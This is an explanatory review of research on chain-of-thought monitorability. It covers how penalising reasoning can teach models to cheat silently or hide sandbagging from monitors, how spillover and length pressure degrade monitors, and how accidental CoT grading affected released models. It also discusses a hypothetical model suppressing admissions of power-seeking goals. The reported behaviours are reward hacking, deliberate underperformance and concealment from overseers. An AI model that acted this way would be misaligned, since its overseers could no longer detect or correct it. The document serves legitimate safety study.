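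Follow-up questions, such as whether the model had used a hint, also helped. Most of the benefit came from the chains of thought the models wrote before replying, rather than from the replies themselves. Scores were very low on one evaluation, about reasoning that favours the user's view, so a high average does not rule out a serious gap.

These results cover models available in late 2025, and the models may sometimes have recognized that they were being tested. The evaluations of misbehaviour also have less to measure when models misbehave less. Guan and colleagues later found that this had caused a false alarm during one training run, when monitorability seemed to fall in an evaluation of sandbagging (deliberate underperformance). The model had largely stopped responding to the prompts meant to cause sandbagging, so the score mostly reflected chance differences between runs.

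The original analysis kept every question on which the estimated effect was above zero. If an intervention has no real effect, about half of the estimates will still be positive by chance. The revised method uses 60% of the 30 runs per condition to decide whether a question shows a clear effect and the other 40% to calculate the score, so the same lucky runs can't both get a question selected and inflate its score. With this correction, too few valid questions remained late in the training run to report a result.

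## What does a model learn when its stated reasoning is penalised?

A developer can also build a CoT monitor into the training and subtract reward whenever the monitor finds a plan to cheat, in the hope that the model will stop cheating. But the penalty depends on what the model writes, so the model can also avoid it by cheating without writing about the plan.

### A worked example

The figures in this example are invented. A model writes computer programs and earns a reward of 1 for each program that passes a set of automatic checks. Honest attempts often fail, so they earn 0.3 on average. The checks have a flaw, and a program that exploits it always passes, so cheating earns 1.

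A monitor now reads the CoT and subtracts p whenever the model writes that it is going to cheat. The model can avoid this by keeping the plan out of its CoT, but some exploits are hard to work out without notes. Suppose this lowers its chance of success by c. The average rewards are then:

- honest work: 0.3
- cheating openly: 1 − p
- cheating silently: 1 − c

Training favours the option with the highest reward, so it favours honest work only if 1 − p and 1 − c are both below 0.3, that is, if p and c are both above 0.7.

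| Penalty p | Cost of silence c | Cheating openly | Cheating silently | Honest work | Training favours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.3 | cheating openly |
| 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.3 | cheating openly |
| 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.3 | cheating silently |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.3 | cheating silently |
| 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | honest work |

The developer chooses p, but c depends on the task and the model. If c is 0.6, no penalty is large enough to make the model honest, and raising p from 0.5 to 0.9 only replaces visible cheating with cheating that the monitor can't see. The penalty leads to honest work only if the model needs to write down its reasoning in order to cheat.

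In the last three rows, the monitor finds nothing to penalise, so a developer who looked only at its reports could not tell the honest model from the two that cheat. Telling them apart would require evidence from outside the CoT, such as a second set of checks not used in training.

The example assumes that the monitor recognizes every plan to cheat. If the model could write its plan in a form the monitor missed, that option would also have to earn less than 0.3. Real training also finds the best option more slowly than the example suggests, because it can only reinforce behaviour that the model sometimes tries. A model that always writes out its plans may therefore take a long time to discover silent cheating.

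### Penalties on the chain of thought

OpenAI found in 2025 that grading a model's chain of thought (CoT) can make it misleading, because the model may learn to leave out incriminating thoughts while it continues to misbehave. A CoT that omits or disguises what drives the model's behaviour is an example of obfuscated reasoning. OpenAI has a policy against grading CoTs directly, though it has sometimes broken it by accident.

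In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026) deliberately produced an extreme case as a starting point for testing a reward meant to make CoTs more informative. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model to write short programs that passed the tests it could see while evading a CoT monitor. From the versions saved during training, they picked one that often cheated and concealed it. Tests the model had not seen showed that 86.3% of its programs cheated.

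The monitor flagged 1.4% of the programs that cheated and 2.9% of those that did not. Out of 1,000 programs, 863 of which cheated, it would flag about 12 that cheated and 4 that did not. A flagged program would therefore be slightly less likely to have cheated (75%) than a program picked at random (86%). The researchers selected this version for its concealment, so the result shows how useless a monitor can become, but not how often training has this effect.

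In another 2026 study, researchers asked whether a model that learns to obfuscate on some tasks also does so on others. They trained Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B, two small open models, on multiple-choice questions with leaked information in the prompt, such as a grader's scores or the user's own opinion. The instructions told the model to ignore the leak, but the reward favoured the answer the leak pointed to. In some runs, an overseer model penalised CoTs that revealed the use of the leak. In others, it penalised only the summary the model wrote for the user after the CoT.

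The researchers had four sets of these questions. Each run trained on three of them, together with ordinary exam questions, and kept the fourth for testing. They also tested the models on a fifth set, never used in training, in which users stated false and dangerous medical beliefs. A model that agreed with these beliefs could cause direct harm.

When the overseer penalised the CoT, the models followed the leaks almost as often as possible on the training tasks, and a monitor flagged almost none of their CoTs. They also followed the leaks on the unseen tasks, including the medical questions, and the monitor still flagged almost nothing. Nobody had penalised the models' reasoning about medicine, so they had learned something more general than which phrases to avoid in the training tasks.

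During training, the leaked information always appeared between the same markers, so the models might have learned only to avoid mentioning anything between them. To check this, the researchers put the leaks in the ordinary wording of the questions. For Qwen3-8B, obfuscation still carried over, though less strongly, when the unseen task was choosing between programs or dealing with a grader's leaked scores. It did not carry over when the task involved the user's opinion, and the result for the remaining task was unclear. The markers explain part of the effect, but probably not all of it.

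This study is good evidence that obfuscation can transfer between tasks, but poor evidence about how often it does. The published graphs show the clearest examples from four training runs, and both models are small and belong to the same family. Cheating was also very easy, because a model can pick the answer a leak points to without working anything out. In the worked example, c would therefore be close to zero, and even a huge penalty would probably not produce honest answers. The researchers note that they did not test behaviour for which the model needs its CoT.

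### When only the answer is scored

Penalising only the summary had a similar result. On unseen tasks, the models followed the leaks without revealing it in their CoTs, although no grader had read a CoT during training. On one medical question, a model gave the answer the user believed was right, essential oils for a burn, and its CoT misled the monitor about why it chose that answer.

This is spillover, a change in the CoT caused by training that scored only the final output. It matters because developers routinely train models to give answers that people approve of, and a rule against grading CoTs doesn't prevent spillover. How much spillover ordinary training causes is unknown. The researchers penalised summaries more strictly than CoTs to imitate the strong pressure developers put on the text users see, but they have not tested a realistic training process.

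Drori and others, who found spillover within the training tasks in 2025, proposed two causes. One, which Korbak and colleagues pointed out, is that the CoT and the answer share parameters, so an update that makes the model less likely to mention a leak in its summary may also make it less likely to mention the leak in its CoT.

The other cause is that the answer is conditioned on the CoT, because the model reads its CoT before writing the answer. Suppose, with invented figures, that the summary mentions a leak 60% of the time after a CoT that discusses it, but only 10% of the time after a CoT that doesn't. If each mention in the summary costs 0.5, the average penalties are

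after an open CoT: 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30

after a silent CoT: 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05

The silent CoT therefore receives 0.25 more reward on average. Reinforcement learning makes everything in a highly rewarded attempt more likely, including the CoT, so silent CoTs become more common even though the penalty isn't defined in terms of them.

These causes call for different remedies. If one network wrote the CoT and another wrote the answer, they would share no parameters. But silent CoTs would keep their advantage if the reward for the complete attempt still trained the network that writes the CoT. Developers could remove that advantage by applying the penalty only to the words of the answer. But in a single network, the penalty could still affect the CoT through the shared parameters. The results for the Qwen models fit both explanations and don't show how much each contributed.

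### Pressure on length

Developers often train models to write shorter CoTs because long ones are slow and expensive. This puts pressure on the CoT without targeting particular content. Anwar and colleagues point out that training shapes the CoT to help produce a rewarded output, while a monitor uses it for a different purpose. Training for shorter CoTs can therefore remove sentences that a monitor needs if the model can reach the right answer without them.

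Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability*, measured how much this matters. They trained three models with 4 to 8 billion parameters on competition mathematics, using three ways of shortening the CoT:

- a fixed limit, after which the training cuts the response off;
- a target length in the prompt, which they tested at 512, 1,000 and 3,000 tokens;
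- a reward for being shorter than the model's other attempts at the same problem.

The three target lengths count as separate settings, which makes 15 combinations of model and setting. For each combination, the researchers measured Mayne and colleagues' normalized simulatability gain, which is the share of a predictor's errors about similar cases that the CoT removes. This gain fell significantly in 11 of the 15. The table shows some of the results. Consistency is the share of repeated answers to the same question that match the model's most common answer.

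| Model and length pressure | CoT shorter by | Gain before | Gain after | Consistency before | Consistency after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, shorter than other attempts | 65% | 29.8% | 33.1% | 90.9% | 90.9% |
| Qwen3-8B, fixed limit | 42% | 29.8% | 29.6% | 90.9% | 91.3% |
| Olmo3-7B, fixed limit | 29% | 38.4% | 38.5% | 91.9% | 91.5% |
| Qwen3-4B, shorter than other attempts | 75% | 32.7% | 23.0% | 89.1% | 84.9% |
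| Olmo3-7B, target of 1,000 tokens | about 70% | 38.4% | 21.3% | 91.9% | 84.4% |

Across all 15 combinations, the change in gain correlated much more strongly with the change in consistency (0.87) than with the change in length (0.46). If a model gives different answers to the same question, an observer can't use any explanation to predict which answer will come next.

A small loss of consistency can lower the score a lot. Suppose a predictor is right 65% of the time without the CoT, and the best possible predictor, which always guesses the model's most common answer, is right 90% of the time. The maximum gain is then (90 − 65)/(100 − 65), or 71%. If the best predictor's accuracy falls to 80%, the maximum gain is only 43%. Olmo3-7B with a target of 3,000 tokens showed a similar drop. Its consistency fell from 91.9% to 83.2%, and its maximum gain fell from 73.0% to 47.1%. Lewis-Lim and colleagues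 estimate that the drop in maximum gain explains more than half of the loss in eight of the 11 combinations where the gain fell.

The clearest example is predicting diabetes from patient records. Before training, Olmo3-7B answered yes for every patient with a diabetic glucose level and no for 99% of the others, and its CoTs named glucose as the deciding factor. After training with the 1,000-token target, it answered yes in 91% of runs for diabetic levels, about half for prediabetic levels and a quarter for normal levels. Its CoTs still presented prediabetic glucose as the main risk factor. The simulatability gain on this task fell from 76.7% to 11.8%.

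It's debatable whether to call this a loss of faithfulness. Glucose still influenced the answers more than the low score suggests, so the CoTs had not become false in the way an obfuscated CoT is. But an observer could no longer use them to predict what the model would do. Simulatability depends on both the quality of the explanation and the regularity of the model's behaviour, so a score alone can't show which has changed.

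Some of the loss came from the CoTs. When the model gave a different answer to the similar case, its CoT about the original case tended to mislead the predictors even before training, lowering their accuracy by 2 to 3 points. Training lowered their accuracy by a further 3 to 8 points in 10 of the 15 combinations. These cases contribute little to the average, but they matter to anyone who wants to know what would change a decision.

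Lewis-Lim and colleagues also tested monitorability by adding cues to prompts and scoring a monitor with g-mean², a measure from OpenAI's evaluations that runs from 0 to 1. When the cue was information about the user's views, no trained model scored more than 0.08 below its original version, even with CoTs up to 70% shorter. The researchers point out that a single sentence can be enough to acknowledge such an influence. Another possible reason, based on the worked example, is that a length penalty is no larger for an admission than for any other sentence of the same length.

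The exception was very heavy compression on medical questions, where the cue was a sentence saying that most colleagues, or most doctors, favoured a particular wrong answer. The score usually fell by 0.1 or less, but with the 512-token target it fell by more than 0.2 for all three models, and from 0.87 to 0.62 for Qwen3-4B. For Qwen3-8B, the monitor judged that the CoT had ignored the cue in 40% of responses that gave the cued answer, up from 6% before training.

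The drop in monitorability depended on how much shorter the CoTs had become, not on their final length. Olmo3-7B with the 512-token target wrote longer CoTs than Qwen3-8B with the fixed limit, but scored 0.49, compared with 0.83 for Qwen3-8B. Some models also followed the medical cues more often after training. A developer who looked only at monitorability would miss this, because g-mean² does not measure it.

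Lewis-Lim and colleagues report that earlier studies of length penalties had mixed results. Kaufmann and others found that a length penalty reduced monitorability in toy tasks. MacDermott and others found no consistent effect from penalising word count, although their models learned to exploit the penalty by reasoning in Chinese.

Anwar and colleagues found a modest decline in a much larger model, GPT-OSS-120B. They trained it to write shorter CoTs and had another model rate each CoT from 0 to 4 on how readable it was and how much of the necessary reasoning it contained. After 200 training steps, the average rating fell from 3.79 to 3.48 on difficult science questions, from 3.87 to 3.63 on competition mathematics and from 3.96 to 3.87 on general exam questions. These ratings measure whether the reasoning looks complete. The doctored physics calculation that leaves out the professor's opinion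 could earn a high rating, so the decline doesn't show that the shorter CoTs conceal more.

None of these experiments covers long tasks in which a model acts on its own, such as running programs and changing files over several hours. Lewis-Lim and colleagues tried to include some, but even models with 32 billion parameters could not complete them reliably enough.

### Can a model control its chain of thought on request?

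To cheat silently, a model must keep something out of its CoT while it works on the task. OpenAI measures a related ability, CoT controllability, by asking models to follow instructions about how they reason. Its test suite has over 13,000 tasks, each combining a problem from an existing benchmark with an instruction, such as to use only lowercase letters or avoid certain keywords. The score is the share of CoTs that follow their instruction.

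In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* reported results for 13 models. The frontier models scored between 0.1% and 15.4% on following instructions about their chains of thought. They often noted in their reasoning that they were breaking the instruction, but kept breaking it. Larger models did somewhat better, but longer reasoning made control harder. A 7-billion-parameter model's score fell by more than a factor of ten during reinforcement learning on mathematics. OpenAI concluded that controllability was unlikely to be a major risk to monitoring at the time.

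Six months later, a new model produced very different results. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) compares CoTs of similar length, because long ones are harder to control. In CoTs of 750 to 1,250 tokens, GPT-5.5 Thinking complied with 1.7% of instructions, GPT-5.6 Sol with 16.1% and GPT-6 Astra with 60.9%. Astra could fill its CoT with an unrelated scene, as instructed, and still answer a factual question correctly.

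Unlike earlier models, Astra gained control over its chain of thought (CoT) during reinforcement learning. OpenAI is fairly confident that significant direct grading of CoTs was not responsible, but had not found the cause when it released the model. If OpenAI is right, a ban on grading CoTs would not have prevented the change. Spillover from training on answers is one possible explanation, but the system card contains no evidence for or against it.

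Writing in lowercase is much less worrying than hiding a plan, so OpenAI also tested concealment directly. It told models to deliberately do badly on a multiple-choice test of dangerous knowledge and to avoid detection. A monitor that read only the CoT caught nearly all of GPT-5.6 Sol's deliberate errors but fewer than 11% of Astra's. When OpenAI told Astra that its CoT was monitored but did not ask it to hide anything, the monitor caught about as many errors as when OpenAI had not mentioned monitoring. Astra can therefore hide most of its deliberate errors from a CoT monitor when instructed to, but these results don't show that it does so by default.

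Astra was also less monitorable when nobody asked it to hide anything. On OpenAI's standard evaluations, it scored below GPT-5.6 Sol at most CoT lengths, mainly because its CoTs were shorter and more often empty or nearly empty. In most evaluations with a large gap, the gap mostly closed when both models wrote longer CoTs. One exception was a set of health questions in which a patient's opinion could sway the answer. Astra's CoTs gave reasons that looked independent of the opinion, so an overseer who read only the CoT would have missed the opinion's influence, even though Astra's final answers acknowledged the opinion more often than GPT-5.6 Sol's did.

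By November 2026, OpenAI had found that GPT-6.2 Astra was even better at evading chain-of-thought monitors in some tests, according to the system card quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*.

GPT-6 Astra failed to hide reasoning that it needed. OpenAI gave it a programming job and told it to secretly solve an unrelated maths problem during the job. The problems were hard enough that Astra normally used 1,000 to 32,000 tokens to solve them. It could solve them during the programming job, but a monitor that saw its CoT and actions detected the extra work every time. GPT-5.6 Sol could not solve them undetected either, and it almost always failed some problems that it could usually solve as the main task.

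This supports the idea that monitoring is most reliable when the model needs its stated reasoning to do the task. But this case was easy for the monitor, because OpenAI had told it to look for irrelevant mathematics, which stands out in a programming task. A plan to sabotage the program would have looked more like the rest of the work.

The number of tasks that require written reasoning is also shrinking. Astra can do many more tasks without any CoT than earlier models could. The system card cites tests by the UK AI Security Institute which suggest that the tasks it can do this way may have become about ten times longer, measured by the time a person would need. As a model learns to do a task without a CoT, c falls towards zero for that task, and a penalty on the CoT becomes more likely to teach the model to leave out its reasoning than to report it honestly.

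## Did accidental grading of reasoning damage released models?

Anthropic and OpenAI try to keep graders from reading CoTs during training, but both have sometimes failed. OpenAI looked for damage to the affected models and found none it could measure. Anthropic reportedly concluded that its mistakes had made one model, Claude Mythos Preview, substantially harder to monitor.

### Anthropic's disclosures

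The earliest disclosed case is Claude Opus 4, from 2025. Graders saw its chains of thought because people at Anthropic were unclear whether training was supposed to avoid this. They noticed the confusion when METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed a risk report on Opus 4 and asked follow-up questions. Anthropic wrote that the review had supported changes to training meant to make its models' reasoning more faithful and easier to monitor.

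In December 2025, Anthropic (2025) added a paragraph to the system card for Claude Opus 4.5, the document that describes the model's abilities and risks, stating that it had continued to refrain from training on the chain of thought. Two months later, however, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 said that parts of the training process for earlier models could in principle have penalised some kinds of unwanted content in the reasoning, though the company had not used those parts for Opus 4.5 or 4.6.

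Anthropic also disclosed a new error in the same system card. The reward had depended partly on the CoT in fewer than 0.01% of Opus 4.6's training episodes (an episode is one attempt at a task). These episodes came disproportionately late in training. In all of them, a simulated user asked for a long report on a topic related to misuse.

In April 2026, Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* for Mythos Preview reported a much larger leak. Reward code had been able to read the CoT in about 8% of reinforcement-learning episodes. The affected tasks were using a computer through its graphical interface, office work and a small set of science and mathematics problems. The same error had affected Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, but Anthropic did not give separate figures for them.

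Mythos Preview was also trained on transcripts from earlier models, and Anthropic had selected some of those transcripts using filters that had access to the CoT. A filter gives no reward, but it can still favour reasoning that looks acceptable by removing the rest.

Anthropic revised its figures in its August 2026 risk report. According to the passage quoted by thezvi (2026) in *Anthropic Risk Report*, the company had trained Mythos Preview on leaked CoTs in 5.1% of episodes. It estimated the share at 0.2% for Opus 4.6, 1.4% for Opus 4.7, 0.27% for Opus 4.8, and 2.7% for the pair Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The August figures count only leaked episodes that went into training, which may be why the figure for Mythos Preview is below the original 8%.

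These figures are lower bounds. Anthropic acknowledged that it found more leaks after believing it had removed almost all of them. Webull, a brokerage site that carried news of the report, described new controls meant to bring the share below 0.1%.

### Did the leaks change Anthropic's models?

In April, Anthropic did not know whether the 8% leak had affected Mythos Preview's reasoning, but considered some effect plausible. Its main evidence came from SHADE-Arena, a test that gives a model a long ordinary task and a harmful side task, with instructions to complete both without making a monitor suspicious. In transcripts with long chains of thought, earlier models completed both tasks undetected about 0% of the time, compared with about 3.8% for Mythos Preview.

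According to thezvi's summary, Anthropic believed by August that the leaks had substantially damaged the monitorability of Mythos Preview, as the SHADE-Arena results reflected, but saw no evidence that its reasoning had become less faithful. These findings are compatible because a model can get better at keeping a secret when told to and still describe its reasoning as accurately as before the rest of the time.

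It is hard to say how much of the change came from the leaks. Opus 4.6 had already shown a large change on the same test with far less exposure. Its CoTs mentioned the secret side task in 26% of cases, down from 74% for Opus 4.5. It completed the side task undetected in 18% of runs with extended reasoning turned on, which Anthropic interpreted as a genuine improvement in stealth. (That figure covers all runs with extended reasoning, so it isn't comparable with the 3.8% for long CoTs.)

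Anthropic suggested two other causes for the change in Opus 4.6. Early in training, the model had imitated reasoning written by previous Claude models, mostly Opus 4.5. Its user-facing responses also sometimes contained text that resembled its private reasoning. Either could have made the model less likely to mention the side task in its CoT.

New models can also inherit the effects of old training methods by imitating earlier models, so the effects of grading CoTs don't immediately disappear when a company stops grading them. Anthropic traces Mythos Preview's training data back through several generations, to models that had some incentive to keep harmful content out of their reasoning.

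Greater general ability may also help explain Mythos Preview's result, but results from a later model suggest it is not the only cause. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, released in July, reports lower stealth rates than Mythos Preview's on SHADE-Arena and a similar test, even though Opus 5 had the highest score Anthropic had measured on its general index of ability. Its lead over Mythos 5 on that index was within the margin of error. Opus 5 and Mythos Preview also differ in many other ways, so this is only weak evidence that the leaks were to blame.

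Anthropic also tested whether its models had started to hide information in the wording of their reasoning. For Opus 4.6, it trained one copy of the underlying model on 11,000 of the original mathematics CoTs and another on paraphrases of them. The two copies did about equally well on competition problems, so the original wording probably contained little useful information that the paraphrases lost. The same kind of test gave a similar result for Mythos Preview. These results are good evidence against a secret code in mathematical reasoning, but a CoT that leaves out an embarrassing fact would pass the test.

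### Could the reasoning have affected the reward?

Letting a grader read the CoT puts pressure on the CoT only if its contents affect the reward. After the April disclosure, one commenter argued that they probably did not, because the affected tasks involved computers, office work and science, where the reward should depend on whether the model completed the task. For example, if a program only compares a spreadsheet with the correct version, the reward is the same whatever the CoT contains.

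The reply was that many graders are language models, and developers often ask them to judge more than the result. A grader told to apply general standards of conduct would naturally mark down a stated intention to misbehave. Even a grader told to judge only task completion might give a lower score after reading that the model planned to cheat.

Anthropic's account supports the reply for at least some tasks. The reward code that received the CoTs sometimes included preference models, which score responses by how good they seem, and Anthropic accepted that this would have applied some supervision to the reasoning. But it did not say how many of the exposed episodes used preference models. The CoT could therefore have affected the reward in 8% of episodes, but it may have done so in far fewer.

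The earlier error in Opus 4.6 affected less than one episode in 10,000, but all of those episodes involved requests related to misuse. A model might well discuss in its CoT whether to comply with such a request, and that discussion would be an obvious thing for a grader to reward or penalize. Grading the reasoning in a few of these episodes could therefore matter more than grading it in many spreadsheet exercises.

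### OpenAI's evidence that monitorability did not fall

OpenAI discovered its mistakes by building a system that automatically detects training on CoTs and running it on past training runs. In several runs, the language models that scored attempts could read the CoTs. The models trained in these runs included GPT-5.4 Thinking and GPT-5.4 Instant. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, the faulty grader scored 1.5% of trajectories (complete records of attempts, including the CoT).

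OpenAI shared a draft of its analysis with Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, and revised it in response to criticism. Redwood's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* (2026) examines two main lines of evidence.

First, OpenAI compared scores from graders that could read the CoT with scores from graders that could not. The two kinds of grader agreed about as often as two graders that could not read the CoT but had slightly different instructions. Any effect of reading the CoT was therefore too small to distinguish from ordinary variation between graders.

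Second, the model's score on OpenAI's monitorability evaluations stayed fairly constant over the affected stages of training. OpenAI also repeated the training of GPT-5.4 Instant and found the score unaffected. This is stronger evidence than a steady score in a single run, where another change could have masked any damage. OpenAI did not repeat the training of GPT-5.4 Thinking.

OpenAI also tested how much CoT grading it takes to change a model's reasoning. All but one of the experiments used more graded samples than any of the affected released models had received, and they did not substantially change the properties measured, which included how confident the reasoning sounded.

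Redwood largely agreed with OpenAI's conclusion. Its reviewer estimated that the evidence removed about 80% of the extra concern he would otherwise have had about releasing the models. The remaining concern was mainly about effects too small or too rare for OpenAI's methods to detect.

### How a rare admission could disappear

Redwood describes a hypothetical model that mentions in 0.1% of the affected trajectories that it wants to gain power. The grader lowers the reward for those trajectories and reacts to nothing else in the CoT. The model gradually learns to stop mentioning its goal but still has the goal.

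For GPT-5.4 Thinking, the share of all trajectories in which this happens would be

1.5% × 0.1% = 0.015 × 0.001 = 0.000015

That is 1.5 in 100,000. The review prints 1.5 in 10,000, which is ten times too high.

Comparing ordinary grader scores would probably not reveal this, because 99.9% of the CoTs contain nothing that the grader reacts to. The average monitorability score could also miss it. As an invented example, suppose a monitor is right in 80% of 10,000 test cases, and ten of its correct verdicts depend on a rare admission. If the model stops making such admissions, the monitor's accuracy falls to 79.9%. Nobody would notice this drop, because chance alone would typically move the result by about 0.4 points.

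The effect on the score could even be zero. OpenAI's evaluations test whether a monitor can detect particular things, such as the influence of a hint or a program that exploits its tests. A model could still reveal all of these but no longer mention its goals unprompted.

Whether such a weak signal could teach a model anything depends on the amount of training, which OpenAI keeps secret for commercial reasons. Redwood suggests the training might have involved ten trillion tokens. The corrected share would then be 150 million tokens. If an average trajectory had 10,000 tokens, the model would have lost reward for its admission about 15,000 times. Both the training total and the trajectory length are invented figures. Nothing in the other trajectories would reward the admission, so even a small penalty might eventually suppress it.

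Redwood argues that even after scaling down by its printed figure, the amount of training would exceed that in almost any published study of how quickly such pressure damages monitorability. The corrected figure implies a tenth as much pressure, so the comparison is less alarming. The correction doesn't rule out the scenario, because no one knows how many penalties a frontier model needs before it stops making a rare remark.

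The grader might instead react to many CoTs, but only slightly, for example by changing its score by one point out of ten in 1% of cases. Redwood thinks that two graders with slightly different instructions could easily disagree in 3% of cases, so OpenAI's comparison could not rule out an effect of this size. Redwood suggests measuring how much access to the CoT changes the reward on average, relative to the usual spread of rewards. But it would expect the monitorability score to reveal any dangerous damage from such a slight influence.

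There is no evidence that the rare-admission scenario happened. OpenAI staff told Redwood they considered it unlikely, but could not share their reasons. They may have read enough chains of thought to know that the model never made such admissions in the first place. Redwood's reviewer estimated a chance of perhaps 3% that the training had suppressed mentions of power-seeking goals or something similarly concerning.

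Even then, a monitor might work for its most practical purpose, because if the model tried to do something harmful, its CoT would probably reveal the attempt. But the developer would have lost an early warning that the model had bad goals, and might pass the problem on to later models by training them on this model's outputs.

Redwood also thinks it plausible that imitation of earlier models and spillover from training on answers do more damage than these small amounts of accidental grading, so it warns activists and company staff against focusing too much on preventing CoT grading. The Anthropic cases suggest the same caution, since Opus 4.6 became much less likely to mention its side task even though the known leaks affected only 0.2% of its episodes.

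### Two checks on the training process

A developer can look for leaks without knowing what they did to the model. One check is to change the CoT alone and see whether the reward moves:

1. Take a finished trajectory and keep the task, the actions and the final answer.
2. Replace the CoT with a different one, or add a sentence to it.
3. Run the reward function on both versions and compare the results.

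If the reward comes from a program that always gives the same score for the same input, any change in the score after editing the CoT proves that the program read the CoT. A language model may score identical inputs differently, so the developer also has to score the unedited version several times and check whether the edit changes the score more than repetition does.

An edit that swaps one harmless CoT for another might leave the reward unchanged even if the grader reads the CoT. Adding a confession, such as a plan to cheat on the task, is much more likely to change it. The developer could also use this edit to test Redwood's scenario directly, without waiting for an admission that occurs once in a thousand CoTs, by inserting an admission into each of a thousand CoTs and checking whether the grader lowers its scores.

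The other check is to read a random sample of the inputs that graders receive and look for CoTs among them. If a leak affects a share r of episodes, the chance of finding at least one case in n random inputs is

1 − (1 − r)ⁿ

The table shows how quickly this gets harder as leaks become rarer.

| Share of episodes affected | Chance of finding a case in 100 inputs | Inputs needed for a 95% chance |
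|---|---|---|
| 8% | 99.98% | 36 |
| 2.7% | 94% | 110 |
| 0.2% | 18% | about 1,500 |
| 0.1% | 10% | about 3,000 |
| 0.01% | 1% | about 30,000 |

Reading a hundred inputs would almost certainly have exposed the 8% leak, if the reader knew they should not contain a CoT. The same sample would probably have missed the earlier error in Opus 4.6, and it is too small to verify Anthropic's new target of 0.1%.

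Sampling by task can make the search more efficient. The known errors at Anthropic were confined to particular kinds of task, and a fault in the code for one task may affect every episode that uses it. A developer who reads a few inputs from each task could find a fault that affects one episode in 10,000 without reading 30,000 inputs. But developers add and change tasks during training, so a check at the start would miss an error introduced later. The first error in Opus 4.6 was concentrated towards the end of training.

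## Does training on a faithfulness test make a model more faithful?

Developers can also use optimization pressure to try to make explanations more faithful, by training a model to score well on a faithfulness test. The argument for this is that selecting for high scores on an imperfect test can still raise faithfulness.

The argument against it is that training can change both the CoT and the model's behaviour, rather than just choose among existing explanations, and so can produce new errors. Even a carefully designed score can reward the wrong habit. Siegel and colleagues warn that a model trained on their phi-CCT, which gives no credit for copying the question, could still learn to mention only adjectives and adverbs, because those are the only words the test inserts.

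On either view, the score on the trained test should go up. But a model that has learned to describe its decisions should also do better on new questions, on kinds of influence that were absent from training, and on tests that work differently. If it has only learned the test, the gains should shrink as the checks become less like the training.

### Counterfactual Simulation Training

Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, turn simulatability into a training signal. Their method, CST, rewards a CoT if it helps a second model, the simulator, predict what the first model would answer to a related question. It has five steps:

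1. Make pairs of questions. In the main version, the original question contains a cue, such as a professor's opinion or a leaked answer key, and the related question is the same without the cue. In the other version, a language model writes a related question, for instance by asking about the least likely outcome instead of the most likely.
2. Have the model answer both questions, and keep its CoT for the original one.
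3. Show the simulator the original question, the CoT, the answer and the related question. If it correctly predicts the model's answer to the related question, the CoT counts as faithful.
4. Have an untrained copy of the model rewrite each unfaithful CoT so that it states the real influence. The copy gets up to ten attempts to produce a version from which the simulator predicts correctly.
5. Train the model to make the faithful CoTs more likely and the unfaithful ones less likely, then start again from step 2, for up to six rounds.

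Leaving out a small constant that keeps the logarithm finite, the quantity that training minimizes is

loss = −R · log p(faithful CoT) − 0.4 · R · log(1 − p(unfaithful CoT))

where p is the probability the model gives to a CoT together with its answer, and R is the weight of the example. To set R, Hase and Potts also have the simulator make a prediction without the CoT. If the CoT turned a wrong prediction into a right one, or a right one into a wrong one, R is 5.

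A model can't score well by claiming that every cue influenced it. If it says a cue changed its answer when the cue made no difference, the simulator will wrongly predict a different answer without the cue. CST therefore rewards only admissions that distinguish cues that changed the answer from cues that didn't. It discourages the model from hiding that it followed a cue, but not from following it.

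One of the test questions was about a man who set a fire in a restaurant to avoid paying the bill. According to the prompt, the Stanford neuroscientist Robert Sapolsky favoured option B, and Qwen3-235B switched from A to B. Before training, its CoT contained a legal argument for B, much like the doctored physics calculation. After training, the CoT contained an argument for A, followed by a statement that the model would defer to Sapolsky and answer B.

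A CoT can correct a prediction only if it would otherwise have been wrong, which mostly happens when the cue has changed the model's answer. Giving those examples a weight of 5 therefore encourages the model to be influenced by cues as well as to disclose their influence. Hase and Potts report that this weight kept the cues' influence roughly constant in large models, but that higher weights could increase it. A developer who tracked only the faithfulness score would not notice such an increase.

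### How far the gains carried over

Hase and Potts measured success on cues with g-mean, the square root of the g-mean² score in OpenAI's evaluations. It rose by about 35 points for gpt-oss-120b on MMLU, a collection of exam questions, and by at least 31 points on each of four other datasets. On SNLI, where the model decides whether one sentence follows from another, the monitor caught 87% of influenced answers, up from 12%, with false alarms below 3%. A monitor that saw only the answers did no better than before, so the improvement came from the CoTs.

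Asking Qwen3-235B for honesty raised its score much less than the 36 points gained with CST. The best of four prompts told the model exactly how the simulation test worked, and raised its score by about 11 points. Since prompting alone helped, the model evidently had some of the information it needed before any training.

The gains also appeared on cues that Hase and Potts had kept out of training, where Qwen3-235B went from 35% to 70%. For gpt-oss-120b, the method reached 81%, while reinforcement learning on the same reward, without rewritten CoTs, levelled off around 67%. Reinforcement learning also lengthened the average CoT from 137 words to 187, while rewriting barely changed the length.

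The training carried over to other subjects too. The next table shows results for gpt-oss-20b, which the researchers trained only on MMLU questions with cues.

| Questions | G-mean before | G-mean after |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU (used in training) | 51% | 79% |
| School science | 55% | 90% |
| Everyday moral dilemmas | 36% | 64% |
| Medical board exams | 25% | 72% |

This is good evidence that the model learned something more general than a few phrases about particular cues. The evidence is much weaker for explanations of ordinary reasoning. On the related questions written by a language model, the simulator's accuracy rose by only about 2 points, and not always because of the CoT. The advantage of seeing the CoT grew from 1.5 to 2.4 points on SNLI and from 1.5 to 3 points on a set of questions about justice. On moral dilemmas and legal questions, the simulator improved just as much without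 the CoT, so the model's answers had become easier to predict. There was no improvement on MMLU.

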